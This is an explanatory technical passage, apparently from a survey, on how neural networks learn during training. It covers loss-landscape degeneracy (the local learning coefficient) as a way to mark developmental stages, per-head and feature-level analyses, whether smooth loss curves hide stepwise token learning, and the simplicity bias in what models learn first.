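The most developed method for finding boundaries measures the shape of the loss surface around each checkpoint. Many changes to a neural network's parameters leave the loss the same, a property known as degeneracy. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this property and is lower when the surface is more degenerate. It can be read as the model's effective complexity, since a model takes less information to specify when its parameters can change in many ways without affecting the loss.

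The definition uses the volume V(ε) of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor, and λ is the LLC. For a single weight w whose best value is 0, the "volume" is just the width of the acceptable range:

| Loss | Width at ε = 0.01 | Width at ε = 0.0001 | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
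| 100w² | 0.02 | 0.002 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.63 | 0.2 | 1/4 |
| 0 (weight has no effect) | unlimited | unlimited | 0 |

An ordinary bowl in d dimensions therefore has an LLC of d/2, however steep it is. The four-weight model from the section on slow training has an LLC of 1 rather than 2 at its full solution, because doubling u while halving v leaves their product unchanged.

Nobody can measure this volume directly in a real transformer. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, a paper first posted in 2024 and later revised, use an existing estimator:

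λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of sampled parameters near w* − loss at w*)

Here w* is the checkpoint's parameters, and nβ controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The sampler starts at w* and takes gradient steps with random noise added, while a penalty of (γ/2) times the squared distance from w* keeps it nearby. If most nearby parameter changes are harmless, the average loss hardly rises and the estimate is low. Without the penalty, each direction of an ordinary bowl raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ), which adds the correct 1/2 to the estimate. For the language model, nβ was 21.7, so an LLC increase of 26.4 means the sampled changes raise the loss by 1.22 nats more on average than before.

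The reason to look for stages in the LLC comes from Bayesian statistics, which gives each region of parameter space a probability based on the data. With n samples, the most probable region is approximately the one with the lowest value of

n · loss + λ · ln n

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.45 and an LLC of 40. With 1,000 samples, their scores are 569 and 726, so the simple solution is preferred because its score is lower. With 10,000 samples, the scores are 5,092 and 4,868, so the complex solution is preferred. The preference switches at about 5,100 samples, where the LLC jumps from 10 to 40. Gradient descent is a different process from Bayesian learning, and Hoogland and colleagues call the connection an analogy. Earlier work did find that small autoencoders went through rapid transitions under both processes, with sudden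 changes in the estimated LLC.

They therefore place boundaries where the LLC curve is momentarily flat. They smooth the curve, calculate its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and mark the points where the slope is zero. They also mark points where the slope is within a set tolerance of zero and closer to zero than at neighbouring points.

### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues first applied this rule to a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no feed-forward blocks:

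| Steps | Change in loss (nats) | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common n-grams, use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

The other model had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression from examples in its input. Each sequence had its own hidden vector. The model saw earlier inputs with their noisy answers, then had to predict the product of the hidden vector and a new input. The loss was the squared error.

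| Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | To answer about 0 whatever the context |
| 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | To infer the hidden vector from the examples |
| 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Specialisation to typical inputs |
| 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Further specialisation |
| 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change found |

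The best answer without context is 0, because the hidden vectors average to zero. During the two specialisation stages, the model kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. Many weights in its final normalisation layer also went to zero. This would make the output insensitive to many other parameters, which could explain part of the fall in the LLC.

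Most of these boundaries don't show up in the loss. Those at steps 1,000 and 40,000 of the regression run do, but those in the language model don't. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000 of the regression run, the loss fell by only 0.12 while the LLC fell by 56. The LLC is useful here because, unlike attention progress, it can be measured without knowing the correct solution in advance.

The falls in the LLC are also hard to explain, because learning makes the model more complex in both the Bayesian example and the saddle-to-saddle theory of deep linear networks. Hoogland and colleagues note that reducing the LLC at a constant loss would also lower the Bayesian score, but they consider a full explanation an open problem.

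### How solid are the boundaries?

The rule runs automatically once its settings are fixed, but Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on those settings: the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and whether the slope is calculated against steps or their logarithm.

The choice of time axis affects some boundaries more than others. If the LLC stops rising and starts to fall, its slope is zero at that point on any time axis. If it only slows before rising faster again, the slow part may count as flat on one axis and not on another. In the language model, the LLC rose on both sides of steps 900 and 17,000, so those boundaries could depend on the axis and the tolerance. The boundaries at 6,500 and 8,500 are turning points, but the dip between them is only 1.57, about 3% of the preceding rise.

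The boundary at step 40,000 of the regression run is the strongest. The LLC rises by 149 before it and falls by 56 after it, and the loss curve changes there too. The turning point at step 320,000 is weaker because the LLC then rises by only 3.56. That is less than the average standard deviation of 4.2 found by repeating the estimates with different random noise, though smoothing across checkpoints reduces the effect of that noise.

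Hoogland and colleagues trained each model with five seeds. They found the first four stages in every language-model run and all five stages in every regression run. In three of the language-model runs, the rule split the last stage in two, but they draw no conclusions from the split because the estimates are noisy late in training.

A more basic problem with the estimator is that the LLC is defined at a minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training is usually not at one. The sampler could then move to parameters with lower loss and even produce a negative estimate. Hoogland and colleagues reply that the estimates are stable throughout training if the penalty is strong enough, and that earlier work also got sensible results away from minima. They have no theory of why this works.

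A strong penalty has a side effect, however. If a direction has curvature h, so that the loss rises by hw²/2, it adds

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

to the estimate. The language model's γ was 100, so a direction with a curvature of 4.6 adds only 0.25, half of what it should. The true LLC ignores steepness, but the estimate doesn't, so it could rise simply because shallow directions have become steeper.

The LLC estimate still differs from standard measures of curvature. In the regression run, those measures started to fall around step 20,000, while the LLC was still rising, and they revealed only one of the four boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues explain that the steepest directions dominate these measures and hide finer changes. That is plausible, but it leaves most of the boundaries unconfirmed by another common measure of the loss surface.

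Support for a stage boundary has to come from what the model does, and some of this evidence is more precise than the rest. The language model's predictions were closest to the bigram probabilities around step 900, and removing its position information had almost no effect before then but raised the loss afterwards. These two changes are good evidence for the boundary because they happen at about the same time. A change within a stage is much weaker evidence, since any change during training has to fall in some stage. For example, attention to the previous token rose both before and after step 8,500, so it hardly helps to place a boundary there.

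Researchers also interpreted the stages after finding them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the LLC evidence as largely retrospective and says no one has yet used it to predict a transition. Hoogland and colleagues present their results as two case studies and suggestive evidence of a link. An earlier abstract by Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, claimed "discrete developmental stages", but the revised paper refers to "approximate developmental stages", which fits the evidence better.

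### Measuring one attention head at a time

A single number for the whole model can hide changes that cancel out. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) address this by letting the sampler change only one attention head's weights. They can also measure the loss on a different kind of text to see which data a head matters for.

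The researchers studied the same kind of two-layer language model, with eight heads per layer. The heads' curves were similar at first and then diverged. An algorithm that grouped the curves by shape largely recovered the types of head that the researchers had identified from behaviour, such as induction heads and heads that had memorised common token sequences. The grouping also carried over to other seeds, with a few errors. But each layer had only eight curves, and the researchers chose the number of groups by looking at the plots.

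The two induction heads had nearly the same refined LLC on ordinary text, but one had a much higher value on computer code, which gave Wang and colleagues a prediction to test. They removed each head in turn. When they removed the one with the higher value on code, the examples where performance fell most involved more punctuation and special characters, as predicted.

The head-level curves also cast doubt on the small dip in the language model's LLC. Wang and colleagues trained three more models with the same set-up and report that some runs had no stage in which the whole model's LLC fell. This conflicts with the five-seed check, where the stage appeared every time. The dip is small enough that differences in noise or smoothing could account for it. In every run, though, the refined LLC of the heads that memorise token sequences began to fall after the n-gram stage. Whether the whole-model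 LLC also falls probably depends on how much the refined LLCs of the other heads are rising at the time.

That fall may reflect a change in what the first-layer heads do. They seem to lose some of the simple sequences they had memorised and start passing information to second-layer heads, which handle harder patterns such as nested brackets. To test this, Wang and colleagues disrupted the information that one bracket-matching head received from the first layer. This raised the loss on nested closing quotation marks, starting at about the point in training where the refined LLCs suggested the change. The evidence is therefore stronger for a change in these heads than for a separate stage of the whole model.

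They also can't guarantee that their LLC estimates are accurate, because the true LLC of a transformer is unknown, but they expect the ranking of the heads to be right.

### Following features across checkpoints

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, looked for turning points in what a model represents. They tracked features, which are directions in the model's activations that stand for recognisable properties of the text, through training with a crosscoder. This is a network that learns one set of features shared across many checkpoints but gives each feature a separate vector at each checkpoint. Training the crosscoder pushes a feature's vector towards zero at checkpoints where the feature is absent, so the vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present.

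Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using a middle layer of each. Some features existed in the random initial network, weakened abruptly around step 128, recovered, and then faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. They interpret this as the change from a "statistical learning phase" to a "feature learning phase".

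The timing agrees with measurements by Belrose and colleagues, who found that Pythia models had moved on from unigram and bigram predictions by step 1,000. So two quite different methods point to a change in the same part of training.

Ge and colleagues also report that feature directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular, and that they rotated more gradually after that. This may partly repeat the first finding rather than independently confirm it. Before a feature forms, its vector is close to zero and its direction is mostly arbitrary, and two arbitrary directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

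The boundary's location is also imprecise, because Pythia's saved checkpoints are far apart around step 1,000. Pythia's learning rate was still rising then, since its warmup lasts 1,430 steps. The n-gram pattern persisted with a longer warmup, but the features would need a similar test.

The uneven spacing affects how long features seem to last, because 20 of the 32 checkpoints come from the first 7% of training. Ge and colleagues report that most features were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. A feature that appeared at step 1,000 and lasted to the end would be present at 66% of the checkpoints but for over 99% of the training steps.

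Individual features appeared at different times, some abruptly and others gradually, so they don't share a single boundary. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while most features related to induction arose between 10,000 and 100,000. Aoyama and colleagues' formula implies that induction heads would start to form after about 400 steps at Pythia's batch and context sizes. The later features may therefore reflect refinements of copying, and researchers would place the "induction stage" at very different steps depending on whether they looked at heads or features.

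So "statistical" and "feature learning" are reasonable names for two phases, but the evidence for a sharp boundary between them is weak. Features also keep changing long after the second phase begins. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), a separate study, compared pairs and triplets of checkpoints and found that detectors for particular tokens developed into detectors for broader grammatical groups even after the model's accuracy had stopped improving.

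## Can a smooth loss curve be made of many sudden steps?

Many sudden steps can average out to a smooth loss curve if they are small and come at different times. Naidu and colleagues point out that most evidence for smooth scaling comes from mixed data and tasks, where averaging could hide abrupt changes in individual skills. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues, makes the most detailed case that language models learn in such steps, but other measurements point to different reasons for the slow, smooth decline.

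### How steps add up to a power law

Suppose the loss above its final value consists of many equal pieces, and each piece vanishes in an instant. The times at which they vanish have a probability density of a · t^−(1+a), starting at t = 1, so most of the steps come early. The loss remaining at time t is the share of the pieces that haven't vanished yet:

L(t) = ∫ₜ^∞ a · s^−(1+a) ds = t^−a

With a = 0.5, the loss halves each time training lengthens fourfold. For 1,024 steps, the expected numbers are:

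| Time | Steps still to come | Remaining loss | Steps per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1 | 512 |
| 4 | 512 | 0.5 | 64 |
| 16 | 256 | 0.25 | 8 |
| 64 | 128 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 256 | 64 | 0.063 | 0.125 |

Each step lowers the loss by about a thousandth of its starting value. A million steps would be invisible on an ordinary plot, whereas ten would produce an obvious staircase.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) made an earlier version of this argument. It proposed that a model's knowledge comes in discrete pieces, that the model learns the most frequently useful pieces first, and that these frequencies follow a power law. The paper tested the idea on a small network that had to learn many separate parity tasks, some much more common than others.

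A rough calculation shows how task frequencies could produce the right distribution of times. Suppose the k-th most common task makes up a share of the data proportional to 1/k², and the network learns each task after seeing the same number of examples of it. The network then learns task k at a time proportional to k², so by time t it has learned the first K tasks, where K is proportional to t^0.5. The remaining tasks make up a share of the data roughly proportional to 1/K, so the remaining loss is roughly proportional to t^−0.5, as in the table.

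Real skills appear gradually, and *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) models each one with an S-shaped curve, much like those of the products in the four-weight model. With a single fitted parameter, the model reproduced the emergence of several skills in a two-layer network trained on the parity tasks. Gradual steps can therefore add up to a smooth loss curve just as instantaneous ones can, as long as each step is short compared with the period over which the steps are spread.

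### Fitting a step to every token

To test the idea on real text, Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of Chinese, English, mathematics and code. It was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks. They recorded the loss on individual validation tokens, each in its own context, across the checkpoints, and fitted a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) to each token's history:

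loss(t) ≈ final loss + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))],  σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Here τ is the learning time, when the token's loss is halfway through its drop. Δ is the size of the drop, and λ is its sharpness. Δ can be negative because the loss on some tokens rises.

Averaging all the fitted curves closely reproduced the measured validation loss. The researchers then replaced the individual drops with one typical shape. They aligned the drops at their midpoints and averaged them, placed a copy of the average at every token's learning time, and added up the copies. The sum still closely matched the rate at which the real loss fell. After the start of training, the learning times roughly followed a power law. The researchers conclude that the shape of the aggregate curve depends mainly on when the model learns each token, and much less on how the loss on each token falls.

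The reconstruction also worked along two axes other than training time: the amount of training data and model size. Fifty runs of a 290-million-parameter model used between 1 and 35 billion tokens of data. Another 60 runs each used 10 billion tokens, with models ranging from about 400 million to 6 billion parameters. For model size, a "step" means that models above a certain size predict a token much better than smaller ones do.

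The reconstruction also worked for a transformer without experts, though only a tiny one with 19 million parameters. Across four combinations of training data and tokenizer (the rule that splits text into tokens), it explained 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in the rate of loss reduction.

Successfully reconstructing the total loss is weaker evidence for steps than it sounds. The average loss is by definition the average of the token losses, so any family of curves that fits the tokens reasonably well will reproduce it. The learning times also come from the same measurements that the reconstruction has to match. The account does gain support from the finding that one curve shape, shared across tokens, was enough for the reconstruction.

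An experiment on synthetic data is more convincing because the researchers chose the mix of difficulties. An eight-layer transformer learned to evaluate arithmetic expressions with one to ten operations, modulo 23. When all lengths were equally common, the loss fell first on short expressions and last on long ones, and the overall loss declined almost linearly, with no clear power law. So the distribution of difficulty in the data can change the shape of the average curve even when the task and training procedure stay the same.

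### How sudden are the steps?

A good sigmoid fit shows that the change is concentrated around some time, but not that it is discontinuous. A sigmoid takes 4.39/λ to go from 10% to 90% of its drop, so with a small enough λ it can fit a decline that lasts for most of a run. Its right half is also almost an exponential decay, so a token whose loss falls fastest at the very start and then gradually levels off could get a good fit even if its loss never started on a plateau.

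The typical drop is also modest. The median Δ was 0.815, which, if the loss is in nats, means the probability of the correct token rose by a factor of 2.3, for example from 10% to 23%. That is useful, but it is hardly a jump from being unable to predict the token to predicting it reliably.

Wang, Yang and colleagues don't report what share of the tokens a sigmoid fits well. The largest set of examples they display has 50 tokens, five from each of ten intervals of learning time, chosen for their high signal. They also describe a group of "unlearned" tokens. They have released a million token histories, so others can count how many have a clear step. A fair count would compare the sigmoid with a smooth alternative on checkpoints left out of the fitting, since a curve with four adjustable parameters can fit a lot of noise.

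*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* offers some contrary evidence from OLMo-2 models trained with several token budgets. The losses on individual tokens were often noisy and had no obvious shared form, though power laws approximated a substantial fraction of them well. The average loss followed a clean power law only when it covered enough tokens. Averaging matters in both studies, but they differ on the shape of the individual token curves. Noise may explain part of this difference, since a slow sigmoid and a power law can look alike in a noisy curve.

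Other work also suggests that not all learning happens in sudden steps. *Rho-1* (2024) describes "hard tokens" that resist convergence during training. Chang and colleagues describe learning after the early n-gram stage as the gradual refinement of predictions for rarer cases. However, Wang, Yang and colleagues found that the loss on the same token fell at a similar time in three runs with different seeds, so the timing of at least the clear drops isn't specific to one run.

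None of this explains the first plateau. The power law in the main run began only after an initial transient, and the learning rate was still rising for the first 30 billion tokens, or 10% of the run. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads had formed by about 5 billion tokens. More fundamentally, the loss in the averaging argument falls at a rate equal to the density of learning times. If that density only decreases, as a power law does, the curve never gets steeper, so it can't have a plateau that ends in a drop. Such a drop requires the density to rise again, with many tokens improving at about the same time.

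### Using the learning times to speed up training

Wang, Yang and colleagues also used the learning times to adjust the mix of training data. They trained a 290-million-parameter reference model and estimated learning times for a billion candidate tokens. They ranked text samples by the share of their tokens that the model learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Then they resumed training at step 2,000 with more of the high-ranking samples and fewer of the low-ranking ones. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mix.

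This result shows that the learning times contain useful information, but not that tokens improve in steps. If every token improved gradually, the samples that improved most between those two checkpoints would probably still be good ones to train on at that point. A comparison with samples chosen only by how far their loss fell would distinguish stepwise from gradual improvement. The gain is also small, so repeating the experiment with different seeds would be valuable.

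The synthetic version had larger effects. The researchers moved 10 percentage points of the training mix from examples that the reference model had learned early to examples it had learned soon after the current step. Training then reached a target loss 2.3 times as fast when they made the change at step 100,000, and 5.6 times as fast when they made it at step 300,000. Examples with learning times far from the current step gave little or no benefit. The drops came earlier with the new mix but were no sharper, as expected if the mix affects when the model learns something but not how it learns it.

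### Several steps inside one token

Even a single token can depend on several skills. To predict a digit in a sum, for instance, a model must add two digits and may have to carry a one. Michaud and colleagues called such tokens "polygenic", by analogy with traits that depend on many genes. If the model learns the skills at different times, the token's loss has several overlapping drops and may look smooth.

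Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the loss by token and by direction in parameter space. When the parameters move a small distance, the change in a token's loss is approximately the slope of the loss along each direction times the distance moved along it, summed over directions. Suppose a token's loss has a slope of −2 along one direction and +1 along another, and an update moves the parameters by 0.1 along the first and 0.05 along the second. The two directions contribute −0.20 and +0.05, but the ordinary loss curve shows only their sum, −0.15.

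They chose directions in which the average loss curved most strongly at successive checkpoints, and added a correction for this curvature. For each direction, they summed each token's contributions over training and grouped tokens whose curves had similar shapes. They discarded directions along which the average loss rose, tokens whose own loss rose along the direction, and tokens that fitted no group.

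Their first test was a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that added three-digit numbers. The researchers knew which output digits involved a carry, so they could check the groups against the right answer:

| Curves used for grouping | Carries in the purest group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each token | 51.4% | 0% |
| Change in that loss | 52.4% | 0% |
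| Loss change due to single weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Loss change along chosen directions | 97.3% | 35.5% |

The ordinary loss separated the digit positions but not the carries. About half of all hundreds digits in random sums receive a carry, so a group with 51% carries is little better than chance. Picking the purest group favors the new method, because each direction adds more groups to pick from. But luck is unlikely to explain the result, because one of the two leading directions alone produced a group with 90% carries.

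The last column needs more caution. Kangaslahti and colleagues define a breakthrough as the point where a curve accelerates most, and call it hidden if it comes on average after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss is flat. Even a gradual curve has a point of greatest acceleration, so the column shows when the groups changed but not how abruptly. Judging that requires looking at the curves themselves, some of which do show sharp changes.

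The second test used a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Nobody knows the correct list of skills for this model. The researchers labelled each group by the parts of speech of its tokens and of the three tokens before them. They kept 26 directions, and 22 of them had at least one group that they could describe with one or two parts of speech. They then refined the labels by hand. One group contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them.

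The evidence for these groups is weaker than for the carries, because many sets of similar tokens share a part of speech and the researchers chose the labels after looking at the examples. They also did not test whether undoing the movement along a direction removes the corresponding skill. The method requires frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute, so they applied it only to small models.

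### Gains that cancel

Along an average direction in the English model, the loss rose on 6,656 of 12,600 tokens (53%), and the researchers left these tokens out. The loss on some of the remaining groups also moved in opposite directions at times. When it fell on noun phrases that rename a noun, it rose on similar-looking phrases such as items in a list, and vice versa.

Mircea and colleagues put such conflicts at the centre of their explanation for the early slowdown in language-model training. In what they call zero-sum learning, the updates that improve some tokens make others worse, so the average hardly moves even though individual losses change a lot. They separate the two quantities with an identity:

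|ΔL| = M · (1 − D)

M is the average absolute change in a token's loss. D is the share of this change that cancels out across tokens. If four tokens change by −0.4, −0.3, +0.3 and +0.2 nats, M is 0.3, D is 0.83, and the average loss falls by only 0.05.

They measured these quantities between each training step t and step 2t, in models from 14 million to 472 million parameters. As the loss curve bent, M fell from about 0.75 to 0.5, which on its own would make progress 1.5 times slower. D rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which on its own would make it ten times slower. Meanwhile, the gradients of individual tokens increasingly opposed one another. Larger models had less cancellation after the bend, perhaps because they have more directions in which different tokens can improve together.

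Mircea and colleagues also considered whether the updates were overshooting the best point for some tokens. This seems unlikely, because the loss surface became flatter in the direction of the updates as progress slowed.

Noise is harder to rule out. If every token's loss went up or down by 0.5 nats at random between two measurements, on top of a shared fall of 0.025, half the tokens would change by −0.525 and half by +0.475. M would then be 0.5 and D would be 0.95, exactly the values after the bend, without any conflict between skills. Cancellation did decrease over longer intervals, as expected if some of it were noise. The opposed gradients don't rule out noise either, because the gradients of individual examples must cancel wherever the total gradient is close to zero, whatever the reason.

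In the two-token language, for example, the gradients after A and after B cancel at the unigram solution only until the model starts to use the current token. Cancellation is therefore compatible with learning in steps. Gradients from different tokens may cancel until the model learns a feature that separates the tokens, after which their losses fall together. On this reading, gradients cancel during a slow stretch, but the stretch lasts because the model has not yet learned that feature.

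### What would tell the explanations apart?

The shape of the average loss curve can't show whether it is made of many sudden steps. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a power law without assuming any steps or any special distribution of difficulty. When the correct distribution puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens, softmax and cross-entropy make both the loss and the gradient shrink as power laws. The loss then falls as t^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much training. Sudden steps would give the same curve if they were spread over training so that the average loss also fell as t^(−1/3).

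The explanations do make different predictions about individual tokens:

| Cause of the slow decline | A typical token's loss | Average change M | Cancellation D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps at scattered times | Flat, apart from one short fall | Shrinks along with progress | Low |
| Conflict between tokens | Repeatedly rises and falls | Fairly steady | Near 1 |
| Softmax and cross-entropy | Falls ever more slowly | Shrinks along with progress | Low |

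The measurements of Mircea and colleagues currently fit the middle row best. Averaging each token's loss over several seeds and neighbouring checkpoints before calculating M and D would reduce the noise. If the same tokens get worse in every seed while others improve, the conflict is real. If D falls sharply after averaging, most of the cancellation was noise, and the shape of the averaged token curves can then show which of the other two rows fits better.

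An intervention would provide even stronger evidence. If a missing feature causes the conflict, giving the model that feature (for example, by supplying the right attention pattern, as Gopalani and Hu did) should reduce D immediately and lower the loss on both sets of tokens. If the slowdown comes from softmax and cross-entropy, adding the feature should make little difference on tokens that the model already predicts well.

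### When steps line up

A visible drop requires a step that affects many tokens at once. A skill that lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in a thousand lowers the average by 0.002 nats, which would be too small to distinguish from noise in most training curves. A skill that lowers the loss by 1 nat on 30% of tokens lowers the average by 0.3 nats. Copying affects a similarly large share of tokens. In the experiments of Şahin and colleagues, nearly a third of tokens completed a pair that had already appeared in the context.

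The gaps between steps must also be short compared with how long each step lasts. In the four-weight model, any number of targets with a strength of 1 would reach the halfway point together at time 4.6, and the loss would have one clear drop. If their strengths ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 instead, they would reach it at different times between 3.2 and 8.5, and the drops would merge into a long slope.

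Synthetic tasks tend to meet both conditions by design. In ordinary text, steps that depend on particular words or facts should happen at different times, and steps coincide mainly when predicting many tokens requires the same component, which the model has not yet learned. In the biographies used by Zucchet and colleagues, attention to names is such a component, so the plateau ends at about the same time for all the people described, even though the model still has to learn each person's birthplace and employer separately.

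## Is the order of learning really from simple to complex?

Whether transformers learn simple patterns first depends on what counts as simple. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* reviews several notions of simplicity and points out that they are not identical. Seven matter for plateaus:

| A pattern is simple if | A simpler case | A more complex case |
|---|---|---|
| It is a low-order statistic | How often a token occurs | How often three tokens occur together |
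| Few tokens interact | Each earlier word counts separately | "Not" reverses the effect of "good" |
| It needs little context | The previous token | A name from the previous paragraph |
| It has low rank | All heads do the same job | Each head does a different job |
| It is frequent | "Of the" | "Burkina Faso" |
| It correlates strongly with the target | A token that settles the next one | One bit of a parity |
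| Gradient descent reaches it quickly | Looking up the current token | An induction circuit |

These meanings can give different orderings. Suppose a corpus of a million tokens contains "at the end of the day" 100 times and "Burkina Faso" twice, and "at the end of the" is always followed by "day". If a model gives "day" a probability of 1% there, learning the phrase lowers the loss by up to 4.6 nats per occurrence. If it predicts "Faso" only from its overall frequency, learning the name lowers the loss by up to 13.1 nats per occurrence. The total reduction is up to about 460 nats for the phrase and 26 for the name. The name is simpler by context length, but the phrase is far more frequent and lowers the average loss nearly 18 times as much.

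Ranking tasks by context length can also give a different order than ranking them by the number of interacting tokens. A pronoun may depend on a single name 50 words earlier, while the parity of the last two tokens needs almost no context but depends on both tokens together.

Measures of a whole model's complexity conflict too. In the BERT runs of *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, the intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many independent directions the model's representations vary in, fell during most of training. It rose only between the jump in syntactic attention and the jump in grammatical ability. The size of the weights grew throughout, so for most of training the model was becoming simpler by the first measure and more complex by the second.

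### Means before correlations in images

The distributional simplicity bias concerns the first meaning in the table. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, proposed that classifiers first use the mean of their inputs, then the covariance (how pairs of inputs vary together), and only later higher-order statistics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that n-gram frequencies play the same role in text. If A is (1, 0) and B is (0, 1) in the two-token language, the mean vector is (0.75, 0.25), which gives the frequencies of A and B. Averaging the products of neighbouring vectors gives the pair frequencies, such as 0.175 for B followed by B.

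Refinetti and colleagues calculated how a single neuron learns to separate two classes. While its weights are small, the gradient depends mainly on the difference between the class means. As the weights grow, the covariance starts to affect the gradient, followed by fourth-order statistics.

For example, suppose two equally common classes are normally distributed, with means that differ by 2 on one feature and by 1 on another. Within each class, the features vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. A neuron that uses only the means gives the features weights of 2 and 1 and classifies 73% of cases correctly. A neuron that also uses the variances divides each difference by the feature's variance, which gives weights of 0.5 and 4, and classifies 87% correctly. Both neurons separate the classes with a straight line, so the second uses more complex statistics without computing a more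 complex kind of function.

To study deeper networks, Refinetti and colleagues made imitations of CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained the same classifier on the real images and on each imitation, starting from the same weights each time, and always tested it on real images.

| Training images | What they preserve | Steps for which test accuracy matched the real run |
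|---|---|---|
| Random images from a normal distribution for each class | Mean and covariance | About 50 |
| Images from generative adversarial networks | Some higher-order structure as well | About 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model | More of that structure | About 2,000 |

For about 50 steps, the higher-order structure of the real images did not affect accuracy. The pattern also appeared in a vision transformer and in a network pretrained on another image dataset, so small random starting weights are unlikely to be the whole cause.

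The evidence is strongest for the step from covariance to higher-order structure. In the theory's technical sense, no probability distribution has third-order structure but nothing higher, so the researchers couldn't build an imitation that stopped at order three. The later rows of the table compare more and less realistic images, rather than one order with the next. Two networks with equal accuracy may also make different predictions.

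Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) found the same order in diffusion models. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, they trained networks to remove noise from greyscale CIFAR10 images. For about 1,000 steps, the loss was the same on real images as on random images with the same mean and covariance, and after that it was lower on the real images. They found the same result with photographs of faces. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) reports that image classifiers use the amplitudes of an image's spatial frequencies, which reflect pairwise correlations, before their phases, which carry higher-order information.

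Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, removed a simple statistical difference between classes by editing images so that all classes had the same mean. Every network they tested learned more slowly. This would be expected if networks rely on means early, but the editing also removed information about the classes, which would slow almost any learner.

Making the covariances equal had mixed effects. One method edited each class differently, which accidentally added class information to the higher-order statistics. Two modern architectures, Swin and ConvNeXt, had a high loss for about 16 passes through the edited data, but the loss then fell sharply and ended lower than on the original images. The added class information was in the data from the start, but the networks took a long time to learn it.

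### Text with a limited order of interaction

*A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to text by controlling how many tokens can interact. In a pairwise model, each visible token separately raises or lowers the score of every candidate for the missing token. Unlike a bigram predictor, a pairwise model can use tokens from anywhere in the sequence. In a third-order model, two visible tokens can also have a joint effect that neither has alone.

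They built these models from attention layers whose weights depend on position but not on content, and squared the output between layers. Squaring a sum of token contributions produces products of pairs, and each further layer doubles the number of tokens that can enter a product. With n layers, the highest order of interaction is

2^(n−1) + 1

This gives third-order interactions for two layers, ninth-order for four and 33rd-order for six.

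Rende and colleagues first trained a three-layer model on artificial sequences with fourth-order interactions. The loss plateaued at the best value for a pairwise model, then at the best value for a third-order model, before reaching its final value. The layers' weights changed in order from last to first. As in the four-weight model, this is because the last layer receives the tokens directly through a skip connection, whereas the first layer affects the output only through products with other weights. In this network, patterns with few interacting tokens are also the easiest for gradient descent to reach, so the experiment can't show whether the order of learning depends on the number of interacting tokens or on how easily gradient descent reaches each pattern.

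For natural text, they trained models of two, four and six layers on simple children's stories, and used each one to rewrite held-out stories token by token. They then trained an ordinary BERT-like transformer on the real stories and measured its loss on the rewritten ones:

| Highest order in the rewritten stories | What the transformer's loss did |
|---|---|
| 3 | Hardly changed after 10,000 steps |
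| 9 | Fell until about step 30,000 |
| 33 | Still falling at step 100,000 |

The transformer's loss plateaued until around step 5,000, then fell equally on all versions for roughly the next thousand steps. The beginning of that drop therefore probably came from learning low-order interactions, which all the versions share.

A two-layer GPT model learned in a similar order without any plateau. Its loss on the low-order stories stopped improving within 500 steps, while its loss on the higher-order ones kept falling. The order in which a model learns is therefore a separate question from whether it plateaus.

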